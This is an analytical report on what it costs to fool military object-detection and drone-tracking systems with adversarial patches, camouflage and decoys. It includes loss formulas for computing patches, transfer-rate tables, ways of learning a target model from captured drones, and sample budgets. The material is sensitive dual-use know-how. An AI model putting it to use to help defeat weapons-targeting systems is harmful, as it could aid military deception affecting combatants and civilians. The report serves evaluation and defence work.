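# What it costs to deceive military perception systems with patches, camouflage and decoys

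## Ways to deceive a military perception system and the parts of their cost

A military perception system combines sensors and software to find vehicles, aircraft, equipment and people in images and report what they are. The images come from ordinary cameras, thermal cameras or radar on satellites, aircraft, drones and missiles. The main software is usually a detector, a machine-learning model that marks where objects are in an image and labels each one, for example as a "truck" or "tank". Armed forces want detectors because their cameras record far more than their analysts can watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a 2022 estimate by an executive of the commercial satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery.

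An opponent can mislead a detector without touching the computer it runs on, by putting a printed pattern, paint or a net on a vehicle, or by parking a dummy nearby. The cost of doing so matters to the system's buyer as well as to the people trying to fool it, because a weakness that can be exploited with a tin of paint is a different problem from one that takes a year of laboratory work. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) recommended that the US Department of Defense estimate what such actions would cost an adversary. They also concluded that older methods of concealment can be cheaper, more practical and often more effective than patterns computed to fool a model. However, they had mainly long-range surveillance in mind, and some systems now in service work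 much closer to the target.

### Systems in use, and how much a person still decides

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense, uses vision models to draw a yellow box around each potential target in live drone or satellite video. Analysts check the labels. A user can then pick a target, compare the aircraft and weapons within reach, and order the strike from the same screen. CSIS puts the number of users at more than 20,000 in May 2025 and infers about 80,000 a year later from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran.

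With Maven, a person formally decides on every strike. But a thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, which leaves little time for a second look even with many officers working in parallel. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that officers "supposedly" review every target, and quotes a Chatham House researcher who fears that approval could become a formality because people rely on the machine's output.

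In small attack drones, a pilot chooses the target on a video screen, and software then holds the drone on it through the final approach, even if jamming cuts the radio link. According to the newsletter Trench Art, large-scale use of this guidance began in 2025 for short-range quadcopters and in 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports a CSIS estimate that the guidance raises hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and mentions a module that sells for $50 to $100. The hit rates are rough because they rest on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, but a gain of that size would explain the speed of adoption. Some drones can also select the target. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview on a Ukrainian news site, describes the Bumblebee, flown by Ukraine's Khartiia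 Brigade. Its software can pick out a target from a stored database, lock on and steer to the hit, with or without a pilot.

A few weapons leave the final choice of target to software. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, judges that Russia has likely fielded one, the V2U, which has no equipment for a link to an operator. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, operators had sent the drone towards the station, and software trained to recognise propane tanks chose the aim point during the final approach. The drone did not reach the tanks because it failed to get round a building. Molfar Intelligence Institute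 and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) adds that Ukrainian intelligence has reported cruise missiles that can also search for and choose targets.

Such weapons are still the exception. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the same reporting, machine vision had until then been used at scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen, and Ukraine is testing target-selecting systems of its own. With target-selecting weapons, somebody sets the destination and the list of things to attack before launch, so nobody is watching afterwards who might notice a garish pattern or a dummy tank with no tracks leading up to it.

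### One vehicle on its way through the chain

*Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes one strike by the Khartiia Brigade. A reconnaissance drone picked up movement at a tree line and zoomed in, showing a Russian vehicle on the operator's screen. The commander ordered a strike, and a drone with AI targeting took off about 20 kilometres away, locked on despite a patchy radio link, and dived. More drones then confirmed the hit. Suppose the vehicle's crew had had a day to prepare, and a detector had been helping the people watching the reconnaissance video.

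The crew can first change what is in front of the camera. The detail that the camera records depends on the ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. A two-metre printed panel is 20 pixels across at 10 centimetres per pixel, enough to keep much of its pattern, but at one metre per pixel it is only two pixels across and the pattern is lost. A thick net or a barn roof works at either resolution because it hides the vehicle completely.

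The detector then proposes boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and the system reports those that score above a threshold its users set. The crew wants the score to fall below that threshold or the label to be wrong. A wrong label may not be enough. When Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone without any deception, one of their three detectors often labelled it a building but still drew a box around it in most frames, so an analyst who looked in the box would have found the Jeep.

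A tracker then links the boxes from one video frame to the next, which makes hiding much harder. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, at 30 frames a second, a pattern that defeats the detector in 99 percent of frames still allows a correct detection every 3.3 seconds. That is enough for good software to plot the vehicle's course. The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. They probably are not, because the viewing angle barely changes between frames, so a pattern that works in one frame will tend to work in the next. The real gaps may therefore be longer, with the detections clustered where the pattern fails.

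The strike drone may carry a different sort of tracker that follows a single object after someone selects it. The tracker stores an image of the object as a template and, in each new frame, picks the box that matches it best. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2026) attacked such trackers with a patterned umbrella that made the box shrink. The flight software treats a smaller box as a greater distance, so the drone closed in until the experimenters could net it or make it crash. The tests used camera drones following people at up to 20 metres, and drawing an explosive drone closer would not protect a truck. But the experiment shows that the tracker can be attacked separately from the detector. The tracker matches an image without classifying the object, so a pattern computed to spoil the detector's labels may not affect it.

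Trackers also fail without any deception. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. The institute lists this among reported glitches. A miss beside a treated vehicle in a trial therefore does not prove that the treatment worked.

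If the system has other sensors, it may compare their reports at this point, a step known as sensor fusion, and a pattern printed for a camera will not fool a radar. A person may then check the result. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues analysed, people review only what the software reports, so no one sees a vehicle that the detector misses, while a dummy that it reports must also pass a quite different inspection by a person.

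The crew's last chance is to deceive the weapon itself. The RAND team's patches stopped working once the camera rose above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), because the image no longer resolved the pattern. An attack drone does come that close, but at 100 kilometres an hour it crosses the last 30 metres in about a second, long after it has locked on to its target.

### Three families of method and two aims

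An adversarial patch is a printed pattern designed by computer to make a model miss or mislabel an object. It covers part of the object or lies beside it.

Camouflage covers most or all of the object. Adversarial camouflage is a computed pattern meant to mislead a model from many angles. Conventional camouflage is paint, nets and covers designed without any particular model in mind, from woodland green to the zebra stripes on some trucks. An army that uses conventional camouflage therefore pays nothing to study the enemy's software.

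A decoy is a dummy object that the deceiver wants the enemy to take for a real target, an inflatable tank for instance.

These methods aim either to hide a real target, so that the system misses it (a false negative), or to fake one, so that the system reports a non-target as a target (a false positive). Patches and camouflage mostly hide targets, and decoys imitate them. Mislabelling can cause either error. In a system built to detect tanks, a tank classified as a lorry is a false negative, and a lorry classified as a tank is a false positive.

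Another difference is that hiding has to work nearly all the time, as the arithmetic of video frames shows, whereas a decoy can be useful even if it works only once. Even a decoy that a reviewer recognises may help the deceiver, because the review takes time. Zhang and colleagues point out that enough false positives could overwhelm the reviewers until they had to ignore the software. They also note that every decoy the defender recognises becomes a training example, which is a drawback for the deceiver.

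### Changing the scene and changing the data

Much of the research on fooling vision models concerns digital attacks, in which the attacker edits the pixels of an image that a camera has already captured. In war, an opponent would have to break into the network that carries the images before editing them. An opponent with that access could do worse things than alter pixels, and preventing the intrusion is a computer security problem.

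Someone who alters the physical scene needs no such access but cannot control what happens between the scene and the model. According to the survey *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022), a physical pattern has to withstand the effects of the lens, the camera's image processing, and changes in distance, angle and light. The enemy controls most of these and can fly higher, approach from the other side, or resize the image before the detector receives it. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), who worked with footage of military and civilian vehicles at ranges of 1,000 to 5,000 metres, caution that even pixel edits can be sensitive to the object's type, orientation, position and scale.

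In the RAND trial, patches added to the images by computer cut detection to nearly zero on all three detectors. When the team printed the patches and took them into the desert, the patches worked only from low altitude, even though the team had complete knowledge of the detectors. A buyer who reads that a pattern defeats a detector should therefore ask whether anyone tested it in print. Photographing altered scale models is an intermediate test. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note for US Army engineers, Yu and Chopra changed the look of 1/35-scale plastic models of two armoured vehicles, photographed them with a smartphone, and found that a classifier did worse. This test includes a real lens and real light, but leaves out distance, haze and movement.

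A deceiver may also lack knowledge of the target model. In a white-box attack, the deceiver knows the model fully, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which changes to a pattern will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the deceiver has no access to the internals, so they usually build or download a surrogate model, design the pattern on that, and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target. Most opponents in a war would have partial knowledge of the model.

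Opponents may also learn more about a system by luck or by buying one. Xie and colleagues note that anyone can buy the same consumer drone and reverse-engineer it. Armies also recover wreckage. The Insider reports that the computing module from the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, and that investigators found code on it showing which categories of object the system would attack. A list of categories falls well short of white-box knowledge, but a defender can use it to decide what to hide and what to build dummies of. Someone who can read the code may also be able to read the model.

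### The cost account

Design cost is the outlay before anybody makes anything: intelligence about the enemy's system, data, computing and skilled labour. Unit cost is the cost of making, fitting and maintaining one patch, net, paint job or decoy. Working life is the time until wear, destruction or an update of the enemy's model ends the deception, whichever comes first. With the number of objects and the period to cover, these give the total:

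total cost = number of redesigns × (design cost + objects × unit cost)

number of redesigns = period ÷ working life, rounded up

The number of redesigns includes the first design. In an invented example, a brigade wants to protect 40 trucks for a year with printed patches. The design costs $50,000 and fitting each truck costs $500, so one round of design and fitting costs $70,000. The total for the year depends on how long each round lasts.

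| Working life | Redesigns in 12 months | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | $70,000 |
| 5 months | 3 | $210,000 |
| 1 month | 12 | $840,000 |

Ten more trucks would add only $5,000 a round. At these prices, how long a pattern keeps working matters far more than the price of printing it, and that depends heavily on the enemy. Zhang and colleagues argue that once a defender has spotted a pattern, retraining the model against it is easy. The deceiver may not find out, and a truck can carry a pattern for months after an update has made it useless. Any figure for working life is therefore an estimate and should be given as a range.

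The formula applies the same working life to design and manufacture, so it needs adjusting when one lasts longer than the other. Suppose a unit keeps 40 decoys in the field at $2,000 each, the enemy destroys them all every month, and the design, which cost $20,000, stays good all year. With a working life of one month, the formula gives 12 × $100,000, or $1.2 million. But the unit pays for the design only once, so the true cost is $20,000 plus 12 × $80,000, or $980,000. Conversely, an update may make a printed pattern ineffective while the frame and fixings remain usable, and the next round then costs less per truck than the first.

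The account covers only the deceiver's spending, not the enemy's losses. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, proposes judging a deception by whether the adversary spends more on engaging a decoy than the deceiver spent on it, and by whether it gains freedom of action. He founded a company that develops decoys, and he says he has proposed but not observed their effect on automated classifiers. His comparison is still useful alongside the deceiver's total cost.

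Non-financial burdens such as weight, set-up time and lost mobility can rule out a method that looks cheap. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch might have to be the size of a football field to work against long-range surveillance, which restricts it to targets that hardly ever move. Xie and colleagues chose an umbrella because earlier attacks on trackers had relied on television screens, projectors and letter-size sheets of paper, which are of little use to a person outdoors with a drone overhead. Conspicuousness is harder to measure and depends on who is looking. A loud pattern on a truck's roof may lower the detector's score but still catch the eye of any pilot watching the video, so the same patch can be a good choice against a drone that picks its own targets and a poor one against a drone with a pilot.

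## Estimating the cost of learning about the target model

The first design cost is learning about the enemy's model, which falls mainly on deceivers who want a computed pattern. The system's owner can raise this cost by keeping details secret, though researchers disagree about by how much.

### What a deceiver can know, and how to find it out

A deceiver who knows the sensor, above all its resolution and the wavelengths it records, can judge how much of a pattern will reach the model. The architecture is the kinds of layers the model has and how they connect. The training data are the labelled images the model learned from, which largely determine what it recognises and in which surroundings. The weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that training adjusts. Anyone with both the architecture and the weights can run a copy of the model, which is what a white-box attack requires.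 The outputs are the boxes, labels and scores that the model returns for an image.

Open publications are the cheapest source of information about a target model. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how Ukrainian companies train drone models on footage from their own operations and on open-source data from social media. Russian analysts can collect much of the same social media footage for little more than the cost of labelling it, but they cannot download the filtered military data that Ukraine's defence ministry lets companies use in a protected environment. The companies choose small models that they can retrain quickly, so a published description may soon be out of date.

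Public base models are another cheap source of information about the target model. Developers often download a model already trained on a large general collection of images, then train it further on their own, a step called fine-tuning. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, note that such models are widely used, and that most organisations rely on public or commercial data sets because they find it too expensive to collect and label enough data. A deceiver can download the same files in an afternoon but has to work out which ones the enemy chose.

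Captured hardware can narrow that down. Ukrainian experts could view the list of target categories on the Molniya's unencrypted computer and the terrain images that the drone used to hold its course. Meduza reports that some drones in the same campaign failed to explode and stayed largely intact. The Molniya's computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars, so investigators can buy an identical one to experiment on. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported the same type of module in a Russian S-71 cruise missile, and identified the camera of the jet-powered Geran-4 drone as a Chinese Honpho TS130C-01. A deceiver who knows the camera's model can use its resolution, the lens and the drone's usual height to calculate the ground sample distance and decide how coarse a pattern must be.

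Examining one recovered weapon may also reveal how others work. According to TechRadar, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister noticed that a Molniya without a control antenna carried an onboard set-up previously seen only on the V2U. But identical computers can run different models, so the deceiver still has to extract the software from each weapon.

Capturing a model also takes luck. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a small Russian attack drone with automatic final guidance that came down in the Kherson region under Ukrainian jamming before it could reach its target and lock on. Had the jamming started a few seconds later, the guidance might have carried the drone through it, and the drone would have blown up. No army can plan such a find, but a side that launches thousands of copies of a model should expect the enemy to recover some.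 The risk is much lower for a system like Maven, whose users view its results on a screen far from the front.

Espionage could obtain anything, including the training data, which rarely accompany a weapon. It is also the slowest and most dangerous route, and its cost depends on what a country's intelligence service has already achieved. If a spy is already in place, the deception adds only the risk of asking for one more file. The service may prefer to use that access differently. Smith and Ingram argue that, for someone already inside the network, attacking the software around a model is often more practical than calculating inputs to fool it.

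The last possibility is to watch which targets the enemy strikes. This requires no access to the model, but many vehicles would be lost. Suppose the enemy normally hits half the vehicles of a certain kind, and a pattern would cut that to a quarter. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the deceiver must expose about 55 vehicles with the pattern and 55 without, and should expect to lose about 41 in total. Using dummies at $2,000 each would reduce the loss to a little over $80,000. Even then, the results reflect the whole chain from detection to strike, not the detector alone, since an operator may have passed over a vehicle for other reasons. Strikes by drones that select their own targets reveal more about the detector.

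The figures for time in the following table are rough judgements for planning and not measurements.

| Route | What it may reveal | Time | Skill | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publications | Sensor, type of model, some training data | Days to weeks | Analyst | Outdated or false information |
| Public base models | Weights from which the enemy started | Hours to days | Machine-learning engineer | Picking the wrong model |
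| Captured hardware | Sensor, target list, possibly the whole model | Weeks after a find | Electronics and software forensics | Live explosives, encryption |
| Espionage | Anything, including training data | Months to years | Intelligence service | Arrest of agents, loss of access |
| Watching strikes | Outputs of the whole chain | Weeks to months | Analyst with statistics | Lost vehicles or dummies |

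### Building a surrogate

A deceiver who lacks the real model designs the pattern on a surrogate. The simplest surrogate is an unmodified public detector. A better one is the base model that the enemy probably used, fine-tuned on images resembling the enemy's. A deceiver who wants to hide trucks has a great advantage because they own the trucks and can film them from every angle and height for as long as they like.

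The designer pastes a starting pattern onto the truck in each picture by computer, varying its size, angle and brightness at random to imitate what a camera might record. The surrogate then processes the pictures, and the designer measures how well it still detects the truck. This measure is called the loss. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, start from a simple one:

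loss = mean score of the boxes labelled "person", averaged over all the pictures

Because the designer has the surrogate's weights, software can calculate the gradient, which is how a small change in each pixel of the pattern would raise or lower the loss. The software shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process, typically thousands of times. The designer then tries the pattern on models not used to design it, to estimate whether it will transfer.

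Attacks can transfer between models because models trained on similar images rely on similar features, such as the outline of a head or a wheel. Transfer fails when the pattern exploits a peculiarity of the surrogate. Yan and colleagues try to avoid this by attacking several stages of the detector at once. One term in their loss lowers the scores, another moves confident boxes away from the person, and a third interferes with non-maximum suppression, which many detectors use to discard overlapping boxes for the same object. They say their attacker knows nothing about the target's internals, but the calculation still requires gradients from some model.

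The invented example of the 40 trucks assumed a design cost of $50,000. That might consist of $12,000 for three weeks of an engineer's time, $5,000 for labelling images, $3,000 for computing, $10,000 for filming the trucks from the air and $20,000 for test flights over trial prints. An AI coding agent can take over much of the programming. If it halved the engineer's time, the deceiver would save $6,000, or only 12 percent of the total, because the filming and test flights would still cost $30,000. The saving would be a larger share for a deceiver who skipped the field tests, but they would risk fitting 40 trucks with a pattern that does not work. A buyer could measure how much time a coding agent saves by giving the job to two comparable teams, only one of which has an agent, and comparing their hours.

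### RAND's experiment on graded knowledge

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much each piece of knowledge about a model helps an attacker. They trained a small image classifier, which gives each picture one label, on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. The classifier labelled 73 percent of clean pictures correctly. They then attacked it five times, each time assuming the attacker knew something different.

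| What the attacker had | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Neither architecture nor training data | 18% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Architecture and training data | 10% |
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |

When the attacker lacked the weights, the team built a surrogate from the information the attacker still had. Without the architecture, for instance, they guessed a network with 32 hidden layers when the real one had 64. In another test, they knew neither the architecture nor the data, and they heavily blurred the surrogate's training pictures to imitate an attacker with a different sensor. Accuracy after the attack was then 20 percent instead of 18.

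The attacker without inside knowledge lowered the classifier's accuracy by 55 percentage points, compared with 65 for the attacker who knew everything. Both attacks left the classifier close to useless, since random guessing among ten classes would be right 10 percent of the time. Inside knowledge affected the attacker's workload more than the damage. Without the weights, the attacker had to train a model, and without the training data, they first had to collect and label their own.

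The experiment is a poor guide to military detectors. The pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and the attack altered them digitally and could change every pixel, including the background. The owner of a truck controls only its surface and perhaps some ground around it. The classifier was also much weaker than others already available for the same pictures, and a model that often has low confidence in its answers may be fooled by smaller changes. It only had to label the one object in each picture, while a detector must also find the objects. The team warned that results would vary and advised the Department of Defense to repeat the exercise on models it actually uses. Their desert trial showed that a printed patch can fail even when the attacker has complete knowledge of the detector.

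### Transfer between families of detector

More recent work gives a better idea of how much an attack weakens when the attacker doesn't know the target model, because it tests detectors and distinguishes between their families. YOLO models, which are popular for their speed, propose and label boxes in a single pass. Faster R-CNN first picks out promising regions, then classifies them. D-DETR uses a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to one another. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches against roadside cameras that watch pedestrians, designing each patch on one model and trying it on the others.

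| Designed on | Tested on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-v5 | YOLO-v2 | 87% |
| D-DETR | YOLO models | 74–75% |
| YOLO models | D-DETR | 16–62% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 4–30% |

Judging by these numbers, the model's family seems to be the most valuable thing to learn. If a deceiver thinks the enemy is equally likely to use YOLO or Faster R-CNN and designs patches on YOLO, the expected success rate is between 45 and 58 percent at the rates in the table. Learning the family first could raise that to about 87 percent, assuming that patches designed on Faster R-CNN work as well within their own family as YOLO patches do. Stealing the weights after that could add at most 13 percentage points. A deceiver who cannot learn the family might do best to design on the transformer, since those patches fooled YOLO models far more reliably than YOLO patches fooled the transformer.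 This advice rests on one study of pedestrians and may not hold for tanks seen from above.

A designer can also cope with uncertainty by optimising the pattern on several models at once, so that it does not depend on the peculiarities of one. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches optimised jointly on two detectors substantially degraded others not used in the design. A second surrogate roughly doubles the computing cost, but computing was only $3,000 of the invented $50,000, so the added protection is cheap.

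Patches that were not optimised for detectors do much worse. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested such patches on Faster R-CNN and four YOLO versions, using mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false boxes. The patches lowered each model's score by between 3 and 4.4 points. Faster R-CNN, for example, fell from 36.9 to 33.6. When noise was also added to the images, it fell to 20.9, and YOLO-v8 fell from 36.7 to 15.9. But the comparison has no case with noise alone, so the patch may have contributed little to the larger drops.

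Comparing each optimised pattern with a random one in the same colours removes that doubt. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) made this comparison for patterns of coloured cells, which it tested on several YOLO models. Any difference between the two must come from the optimisation, not from the colours or the covering. Buyers should ask for transfer results in this form, because a supplier could otherwise present the effect of any bright sheet as evidence of a good design.

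Vision-language models, which process images together with text, make the estimate harder. An open-vocabulary detector such as Grounding DINO looks for whatever the user types, so a deceiver must also guess the wording. But many vision-language models reuse a few public components for processing images, so the deceiver has an obvious place to start. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) addresses physical attacks on the versions that run on small onboard computers. Transfer rates between YOLO and D-DETR don't predict how well attacks transfer to vision-language models, so a buyer of such a system needs separate tests.

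### From laboratory models to commercial systems

An attack that transfers well to another laboratory model may still fail against a finished product. The best evidence comes from cars, because researchers can buy them. Published attacks on traffic-sign recognition have succeeded much less often against commercial systems than results on academic models had led people to expect.

One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the location of a sign once they recognise it, and keep it for a while even if they don't detect the sign in the next frames. An attack that hides a stop sign must therefore work throughout the car's approach. Suppose the system has ten chances to detect the sign, and a sticker hides it each time with 90 percent probability. If the chances are independent, the sign stays hidden for the whole approach only about 35 percent of the time. Storing detections helps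 an attack that fakes a sign, because one mistaken recognition may be enough.

The same reasoning applies to a military system that keeps a vehicle on the map after a single detection. A frame-by-frame success rate will overstate a patch's effectiveness against such a system and understate a decoy's, because one detection is enough. Both the buyer and the deceiver need to know the system's rules for keeping and discarding detections before they can use that rate to estimate how well either will work. Those rules are in the surrounding software, so even stealing the model's weights would not reveal them.

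A finished product can still be easy to fool. Xie and colleagues used a patterned umbrella to exploit the way a drone's flight software responded to the tracker's output. A deceiver who can buy the product may find weaknesses that studying the model alone would not reveal. Military systems are harder to buy, but drones assembled from commercial parts may share some software with civilian products.

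### How much secrecy is worth

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers make attacks look too easy, because published attacks tend to assume unlimited access to the model and skip the reconnaissance a real attacker would need. One of their examples is an attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. It assumes that the attacker, a doctor or nurse, fully knows the detection model and at least 30 percent of a week's access log, or almost 25,000 entries in the data used. A physician who saw 20 patients a day for seven days would observe about 140. Anyone with the privileges to learn the rest could probably bypass the detection model altogether.

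They add that a model's owner can detect and block reconnaissance by monitoring traffic, since many black-box methods send the model large numbers of slightly different inputs and study its outputs. The objection is stronger on a battlefield, where a deceiver can hardly show an enemy drone thousands of slightly different trucks.

The opposing argument is that a deceiver can learn most of what they need about the target from a public model. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) examined classifiers built on public backbones. A backbone is the pre-trained part of a model that turns an image into a list of numerical features, from which a smaller added part works out the answer. The paper's attack used only the backbone and no knowledge of the added part. It was nearly as successful as a white-box attack and clearly beat a strong black-box attack that could make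 many queries. The tests covered 352 models from 21 families of backbone, according to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the same work. The thesis adds that knowing the backbone's weights helped an attacker as much as knowing everything else about the target.

This is a serious problem for an owner who has fine-tuned a public model and kept only the result secret. Monitoring does not help, because the deceiver sends no queries to the real system. But the experiments share two weaknesses with RAND's, since they altered images digitally and tested classifiers. They also assume that the deceiver knows which backbone the owner used. The backbone is easier to guess than a full set of weights, because a determined deceiver can try the most popular candidates one after another or design against several at once.

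Secrecy therefore seems most valuable for the choice of base model and detector family, which a job advertisement or conference talk can reveal. Zhang and colleagues likewise advise the Department of Defense to protect the details of its models and training data. Keeping only the fine-tuned weights secret helps less, but encrypting them on a drone is still sensible because a captured copy would otherwise reveal the architecture and often the base model.

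An owner might also prepare for theft by keeping spare models. Zhang and colleagues tested this on their small classifier by splitting the training data into three parts and training a separate model on each. If an enemy stole the model in use, the owner would switch to another, and the thief would be limited to a black-box attack again. But each model was weaker because it had less data to learn from. Under a black-box attack, the three models were 10 to 12 percent accurate. A single model trained on all the data was 18 percent accurate under a black-box attack and 8 percent accurate once an attacker had its weights. Splitting the data would therefore lower accuracy by 6 to 8 points against outsiders and raise it by 2 to 4 points against a thief.

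## Estimating the cost of printed adversarial patches

A printed patch costs little more than a poster. Whether it is worth the money depends on how well the pattern works once it is printed and seen from different distances and angles, and the published trials have produced conflicting results on this. The designers in every trial had full knowledge of at least one model they attacked, so a lack of information about the target cannot explain all the failures.

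### How software computes the pattern

The designer computes the pattern in the same way as on a surrogate, by adjusting its pixels over and over to lower a loss. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used this loss to hide cars:

loss = highest objectness score + 0.01 × unprintability + 2.5 × roughness

The objectness score is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object of any kind. The loss contains only the highest score in each picture, so the software adjusts the patch to hide whichever car is still easiest to detect.

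To calculate unprintability, the software measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest printable colour and adds up the distances. For example, if red, green and blue each run from 0 to 1, a pure green pixel is (0, 1, 0). If the nearest printable colour is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), the distance is √(0.1² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.37.

Roughness is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A smooth pattern has broad areas of similar colour, which a printer and a distant camera can both reproduce, but too much smoothing removes the features that mislead the detector. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the weight of the penalty on roughness for a patch laid around a car. The patch lowered the detector's scores by an average of 33 percent with a weight of 0, 81 percent with a weight of 1, and 47 percent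 with a weight of 40, which left the pattern almost a single colour.

To imitate different views, Du and colleagues randomly resized each pasted copy, rotated it by up to 20 degrees either way, changed its contrast by up to 20 percent, and varied its brightness and noise. Averaging the loss over many such copies favours a pattern that works fairly well in most views over one that works perfectly in only one.

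Both teams also simulated rain, fog, snow and autumn colours when designing patches, and concluded that this did not help because the resulting patches lowered the scores less. But Woo and Lee's figures for mean average precision suggest that it did help. Their roof patch cut the detector's mean average precision to 6.0 out of 100 when designed without simulated weather and to 4.1 when designed with it, and the other two layouts they tried show the same pattern. A designer might as well try both versions, since the extra simulation takes only computing time.

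A pattern that has to work in many views is much weaker than one made for a single view. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this drop in effectiveness on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes around objects. The model missed the vehicle in all 24 pictures when they computed a separate patch for each one. A single patch for the whole fleet worked in 14 of the pictures, and in only 10 once they limited it to printable colours and a plausible design. Nobody knows beforehand exactly what picture the enemy will take, but a patch made for one parked vehicle at a known site may well work better than one meant for every truck in a brigade.

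Shrestha and colleagues also tested their printer's colour range by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours, which came out about 46 percent less vivid than requested. Restricting the pattern to the measured colours made it more successful against three of six segmentation models and less successful against two of four detectors. The test takes one sheet of paper and a scan, but a designer cannot predict whether restricting the colours will help.

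### What the job costs

Designing a patch takes modest computing power. Woo and Lee used a single Nvidia RTX 4070, a graphics card for video games that launched at $599 in 2023. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues adjusted most of their patches 150,000 times on one desktop computer with an older card. Labelling the pictures can also be almost free for a deceiver who has the target model. Du and colleagues used the detector to mark the cars in their pictures and only removed its mistakes by hand.

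Field work costs more. Du and colleagues took 1,408 pictures of their two sites to design and check the patches, then needed staff and civil aviation approval to film the printed versions. They give these costs as a reason for not testing every combination of light and movement.

This budget covers a patch on roughly that scale, designed by someone who already has the model. The prices are planning assumptions.

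| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics card | One RTX 4070 | $600 |
| Engineer | Two weeks at $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Filming the site | One day with drone and pilot | $1,500 |
| Trial prints | Ten sheets at $30 | $300 |
| Test flight | One day with drone and pilot | $1,500 |
| Total | | $11,900 |

The graphics card is 5 percent of the total. The $50,000 design in the 40-truck example cost more because it included more filming and labelling and a longer series of test flights. A buyer who wants to attack a system before accepting it can often get the model from the supplier, and will probably pay closer to the lower figure.

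Du and colleagues printed their roof patch on a one-square-metre sheet of coated A0 paper (1,189 by 841 millimetres). This paper is adequate for an afternoon's filming but would not survive a week of rain on a truck. Outdoor vinyl might cost $40 per square metre, a backing board and straps another $40, and an hour's labour $30, for a total of $110 per truck. Patches for forty trucks would then cost $4,400, and the first round would cost $16,300 including the design.

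### RAND's Jeep in the desert

RAND's trial with a Jeep in the Californian desert produced the most discouraging result for a deceiver. Hartnett and colleagues describe the trial in more detail than the RAND report does. The team trained Faster R-CNN separately on satellite images, on images from aircraft, and on images of a Humvee taken by a low-flying drone. They computed patches against each version and first added the patches to test images digitally.

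The results below are for the larger patches, which were 320 pixels across. The first number in each cell is mean average precision, which is lowered by false boxes. The second is average recall, which depends only on how many real objects the detector finds and how well its boxes fit. Both are out of 100.

| Training images | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 5 / 12 | 3 / 7 | 2 / 3 |
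| Aircraft | 45 / 62 | 27 / 38 | 0 / 1 |
| Low-flying drone | 71 / 77 | 71 / 76 | 2 / 73 |

Precision fell to nearly zero in every case, but only the detector trained on aircraft images clearly stopped finding its targets. The satellite detector scored only 5 to begin with, compared with 28 for the winner of a public contest on the same kind of images, so its precision had little room to fall. The drone detector still drew a box around the Humvee almost as often as before, but ranked false boxes above it. An analyst using it would have seen a picture cluttered with false boxes.

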